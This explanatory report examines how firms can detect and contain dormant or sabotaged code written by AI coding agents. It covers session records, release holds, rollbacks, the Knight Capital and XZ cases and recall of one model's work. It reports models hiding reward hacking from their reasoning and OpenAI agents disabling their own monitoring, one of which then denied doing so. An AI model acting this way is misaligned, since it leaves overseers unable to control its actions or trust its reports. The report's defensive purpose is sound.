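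Google looked for reward hacking, which is taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

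If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned would have grown roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run without the accidental penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

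Training made some kinds of reasoning less likely to appear, so the model need not have intended to deceive anyone. Google could still count the shortcuts the model didn't mention because they left signs in the solutions. Similarly, a session record keeps the agent's actions even when its reasoning is uninformative. Dormant code is harder to judge because a date check looks much the same whether it is meant for a sale or for sabotage, and the agent's reasoning may be the main way to tell them apart.

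OpenAI has also accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no clear loss in its ability to monitor them. It could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough grading pressure would make reasoning less useful to monitors. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists the exposure of models' reasoning to grading pressure among the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August. Three of the leading developers have now made this mistake, and a firm that buys access to a model cannot easily tell whether the mistake affected the agent writing its code.

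### Agents that weakened the monitoring

An agent can also interfere with the monitoring itself. In October 2026, OpenAI reported two recent cases during routine internal engineering work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), each agent considered whether to keep a safeguard and then took an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken it. One agent stopped alerts from reaching the security team. The other removed the monitoring from a program it was moving and later told the user that it had not done so.

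Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that nothing stopped either run automatically and that neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately. If OpenAI used similar ratings in March, its count of zero cases at the highest level would not have ruled out cases like these.

The October cases also show how useful a session record can be. In the second case, the agent gave the user a denial, but the record contained the discussion that led to the removal.

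OpenAI has seen several other cases in which an agent that was being monitored started a new job with monitoring turned off. The company has since instructed its automatic reviewer, which all internal Codex users must use, to block attempts to disable this monitoring. It also plans to require an argument that each category of work is adequately monitored, and to automatically stop work that doesn't meet this requirement.

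OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour yet, but that it could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too single-mindedly. It plans to compare how models treat monitoring in matched situations, rerun the agents from the same point and examine the models' internal activity. The motive matters less for designing a monitoring system than for judging the model, because a safeguard that an agent can turn off by misreading an instruction would not stop an agent from turning it off deliberately.

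### From an alert to a release

A monitor that reads a session afterwards cannot prevent what the agent has already done. This is a serious weakness when the agent has deleted files or sent data to a stranger, but it matters less for dormant code, which does its harm later. OpenAI's 30 minutes is shorter than Amazon's minimum canary of an hour, and a change at Amazon takes four or five working days to reach every region. An alert would therefore often arrive in time to stop the release, if it were sent to the release system.

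Suppose an agent finishes its change to the price lookup at 2 pm and the change enters a canary an hour later. At 3:10 pm, the monitor raises an alert about the agent's session. The release system should then be able to find every change that came from that session and stop widening their release. An engineer reads the session, and if the alert was false, the rollout continues after a short delay. If the agent did something suspicious, the firm withdraws the changes and reviews other work by the same version of the model.

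To make this possible, the provenance record for each change would have to identify the session and the model version that produced it. Several details affect whether such a record would work:

- The system that runs the agent should write the entry. An agent that gives a false answer about removing a monitor could also give a false account of where a change came from.
- One change may contain work from several sessions, including those of other agents that the first one started. The record has to list them all.
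- The entry should say whether the monitor read the whole session, a part of it or none. A reviewer who sees no alert could otherwise mistake a session that nobody monitored for a clean one.

With the last entry, a firm could also refuse to release agent-written code without a complete session record. This rule would be strict, and a firm that samples its traffic would have to read many more sessions. To reduce the reading, the firm could apply the rule only to critical services, or have the monitor read the relevant sessions when a change is about to enter its canary. The monitor could then just sample most of the sessions that lead to no release.

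Holding a change automatically is reasonable because a false alarm does little harm. At 46 alerts a week, even delaying each flagged change by a day would hardly slow a company that makes thousands of changes. Recalling a change that has been in service for months is riskier because later work may depend on it, so a person should make that decision.

OpenAI has documented part of this link for its customers, but not the part that reaches the release system. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews agents' reasoning and actions afterwards for problems such as destructive changes or the mishandling of sensitive data. The service can stop some conversations automatically, depending on how the customer's software connects to the model. Customers can follow each alert to identifiers for the request and response concerned, and use these to find the affected work in their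 own records.

The guidance tells customers to halt further actions, preserve the records and have a person review any changes already made. It warns that stopping a conversation does not undo what the agent has already done, and that a flag does not prove the agent did anything wrong. It does not describe how to hold or recall a software release. A firm could add that step by saving the identifiers with every pull request and having its release system check them against new alerts.

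The link is also useful in the other direction. When a canary's execution record shows a branch that never ran and whose purpose is unclear, an engineer could open the session in which the agent wrote it and look for why the agent added the condition. Reading one session closely is much more practical than reading all of them.

Such questions may come up months or years after the session, as they did with the WordPress plugins. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. That helps with a campaign that lasts a few weeks, but not with code that activates after a year. OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history, and that an alert can lack its stated reason when the customer has opted out of data retention. A firm that wants to trace old code to its session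 therefore has to keep its own records for as long as the code is in use. It also has to protect those records, because they will contain whatever the agent read, including any passwords or customers' details.

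## How can harm be limited once dormant code has activated?

A canary protects customers by exposing only a few of them to new code, and that protection ends when the rollout is complete. Suppose the online shop's price lookup contains dormant code that makes every request fail once it activates. If it activates two months after the rollout, it will affect all customers, and if the condition is a date, requests will fail in all regions at about the same time. The damage then depends on how quickly the operator can stop the harm and how much of it they can undo.

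### What a rollback can undo

Rolling back to an earlier version ends a crash if that version lacks the dormant code. The shop shows prices again, and the firm has lost some sales.

Rolling back the code leaves corrupted records in place. Suppose the code starts altering delivery addresses on 1 March and somebody notices on 10 March. The firm can restore its database from 28 February, but that copy lacks more than a week of genuine orders, which staff must reconstruct from sources such as payment logs. If the firm keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices the problem for 45, every backup contains false addresses.

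A rollback can't undo a data leak. In June 2025, Google took 40 minutes to roll out its emergency switch, a response that Congdon considers quite fast. In that time, an outsider copying 1,000 customer records a minute could take 40,000.

### When the previous version has the fault too

Engineers often respond to a sudden failure by undoing the latest change. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) how Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, made a failure worse by doing this on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The failure was an accident, but the code responsible had been dormant for nine years.

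Knight's order router, which sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares already traded for each order, and did not retest the old function. In July 2012, it added code to the router for a new trading programme starting on 1 August. Knight intended this code to replace the old function, and reused the setting that had once turned that function on.

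Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. The programme had not started, so this gradual rollout could show little about how the code would handle the programme's orders. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

On 1 August, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and activated the old function, which kept trading after it had filled each customer's order. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers. This rollback restored the old program but did not change the incoming orders, which activated the old function on those servers too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

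Rolling back to a recent version may not remove deliberately planted code. If the code was added to a price lookup in March and activates in September, the August version contains it too. Going back to February would remove it, but would also remove six months of features and security fixes. A team that releases 20 changes a day would lose about 3,600 changes.

Engineers have to establish which code caused the harm and what activated it. They should copy the logs and memory of an affected machine before restarting anything, because a restart can erase the evidence. Error reports or an execution record may identify the code, and the project's history then shows who added it and which versions include it. If an agent wrote the code, the session record may show why it did so.

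Engineers can also find the change that introduced the dormant code by testing older versions. If each test halves the range, they need 12 tests to search 3,600 changes. They have to recreate the activation condition in each test, or every version will look healthy.

### Eleven weeks to recover from the XZ backdoor

A careful recovery can take a long time even when people find the code before it does much damage, as happened with the XZ Utils backdoor in 2024.

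| Date in 2024 | Step | Days since the revert |
|---|---|---|
| 28 March | Debian reverts to older code | 0 |
| 31 March | A developer reports further sabotage | 3 |
| 15 April | First draft of a review of the author's work | 18 |
| 29 May | Finished review and clean releases | 62 |
| 15 June | Debian adopts a clean release | 79 |

Debian reverted xz-utils to version 5.4.5 because going back one version would not have been enough. Debian's advisory, quoted in Ubuntu's *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, lists a range of compromised packages starting on 1 February. Debian's *stable changelog* gives the dates of the revert and of the return to a clean release.

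In *consider downgrading xz-utils further*, a Debian developer calls the distribution's revert to an earlier version an emergency stopgap, because the team did not yet know everything the hidden code did or whether earlier versions contained other parts of the attack. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, appeared to have gone back to version 5.4.2.

On 31 March, Loganaden Velvindron replied to Freund's report, saying that the same author had also disabled a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach. Removing only the backdoor would have left this sabotage in place. Lasse Collin, the other maintainer, re-examined each of the author's changes. His notes on Tukaani, the project's website, trace the disabled sandbox to one stray character in a build file.

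Collin's notes cover 16 months of changes. He judged most of them sound, some after minor corrections, and found sabotage only in changes from early 2024, so Debian's choice of 5.4.5 turned out well. Writing as Larhzu (2024) in *xz backdoor*, Collin adds that the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the shared source history, only in the release files that the malicious author had built.

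### Limits that work before anyone knows the cause

A firm can't wait eleven weeks to contain the harm, so it needs limits that work whatever the cause. The simplest is to give each service only the permissions it needs. If the price lookup can read prices but not customers' records, dormant code inside it can't leak those records directly.

Limits on outgoing traffic add a second barrier. If the price lookup is allowed to contact only its database and the shop's website, the network blocks any attempt to send data elsewhere and can raise an alarm. As with feature flags, someone other than the code's author should approve any change to these limits.

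The XZ attacker sabotaged the sandbox, which shows that attackers may target such limits too. A missing sandbox may cause no error. Collin describes it as accepted practice to run a program without a sandbox on systems that don't support one, because the program otherwise wouldn't run there at all. Operators should therefore test their limits regularly, for example by having a harmless program attempt something forbidden.

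An emergency switch helps only if a person or an automatic check triggers it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The firm built up positions of about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or nearly $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, an automatic limit could have taken effect within about a second.

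The SEC also mentions a simpler control, which compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. It would have worked without anyone knowing that the old function existed. In the 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the problem, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Its staff also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

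Automatic limits work best against sudden harm, but a slow leak could stay below them. The firm also has to decide what happens when a safeguard fails. After its 2025 outage, Google promised to let requests through if a check in Service Control stops working, which Congdon considers wise. That is reasonable for a quota check, but a password check should block requests when it fails.

Backups are useful only if the firm has practised restoring them, and a careless test can cause losses. After a weekend recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Firms should keep some backups where the live services can't alter them. A backup of a whole machine may contain the dormant code as well as the data, so engineers should restore it in isolation first.

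For a few critical functions, a firm can run several independently written versions and compare their answers, a technique called *N-version programming*. If dormant code makes one of three price lookups return wrong prices, the system uses the price that the other two agree on. The comparison would not reveal a data leak, because a version that leaks data can still return the right price.

N-version programming works best if the versions fail independently, and they often don't. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which separately written versions failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. A few kinds of fault accounted for most of the shared failures. Programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. The paper also cites Hatton, who found that using several versions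 can improve reliability even if their failures aren't fully independent.

### Ten services with one author

Many services now run code written by the same AI system. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of the code that goes into service without human changes. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). If many of these agents run on the same model, the code they write does not come from 30,000 independent sources.

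Suppose a firm has ten services, and each has a 1% chance of failing on a particular day. If the failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.01¹⁰. If one common cause makes either all of them fail or none, those chances are 99% and 1%.

| Outcome | Independent failures | One common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one service fails | 9.6% | 1% |
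| At least two fail | 0.43% | 1% |
| All ten fail | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The average is the same in both columns. With a common cause, the firm has fewer bad days, but on each of them it loses everything at once, including any backup services. The probability that a main service and its backup both fail would be one in 10,000 if they were independent, but one in 100 if they shared the cause.

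Even a small shared risk makes simultaneous failure much more likely. Suppose ten services each have a 1% risk of failure, and a common cause accounts for a tenth of that risk. The probability that all ten fail together is then about 0.1%, or 10¹⁷ times what it would be if their failures were independent.

Real services written by one model probably fall between the two columns. The model writes different code for each task, and a backdoored model may insert a flaw only where its cue appears. But if the model puts the same date condition in all ten services, they will fail on the same day even if the firm released them months apart.

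*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) presents a way to measure how much failures coincide and applies it to 12 models and 224 programming problems in five languages. A firm could run such a test before relying on two models to write code independently, although the test would measure only shared mistakes and not shared sabotage. The firm could also have a different model or a person write the substitute services and emergency switches.

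### Recalling one model's work

If a firm learns that one version of a model has planted harmful code, it can use its provenance records to find the other changes that version made, but someone then has to re-examine those changes.

The Linux project attempted a recall of this kind in April 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota had experimented with deliberately submitting faulty code. Cook (2021), in *Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, quotes the original plan, which was to remove all the group's submissions until reviewers had checked them again. Two weeks later, the Linux Foundation's technical board published its results. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* gives the figures for 435 changes connected with the university:

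- 349 were correct.
- 39 were wrong and needed fixing.
- Later changes had already fixed 25.
- 12 no longer mattered.
- Nine were older than the research group, and the author of one had asked for its removal.

The 39 faulty changes may have been honest mistakes. Cook wrote early in the review that the vast majority of submissions seemed to be in good faith, and nobody re-examined 435 changes by other authors to see how many would normally be faulty.

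Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about whether to remove all the changes before reviewing them. One argued that this was prudent at any sign of foul play, while another replied that a project can't blindly undo 400 changes. The maintainers reviewed each proposed removal and dropped it if the original change was valid. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that they removed 37, so removing everything would mostly have undone good work.

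A reader on LWN counted 85 reviewers in the board's report, or one for every five changes. A recall of a coding agent's work could be far larger. If a firm makes 10,000 changes a week and one model version writes 90% of them for 13 weeks, the firm would have to re-examine 117,000 changes. At 15 minutes each, this would take 29,250 hours, or a year's work for about 14 people. At five changes per reviewer, the firm would need about 23,000 reviewers.

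An AI reviewer based on a different model could reduce the work. If it flagged 1% of the changes and people spent half an hour on each, they would need 585 hours, or about 15 people for a week. But it would miss some harmful changes, and all of these changes have already passed at least one review. Even if the AI doesn't flag them, people should read changes to services that handle money or personal data, and any code that has never run in live use.

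While the review continues, the firm can narrow the affected services' permissions and switch off features it doesn't need. Removing all 117,000 changes would be riskier, because other authors' later work depends on them and some of them fix security flaws. The recall also has to include packages the agents added and programs they built, because the source changes may not contain all of the harmful code, as happened with XZ Utils.
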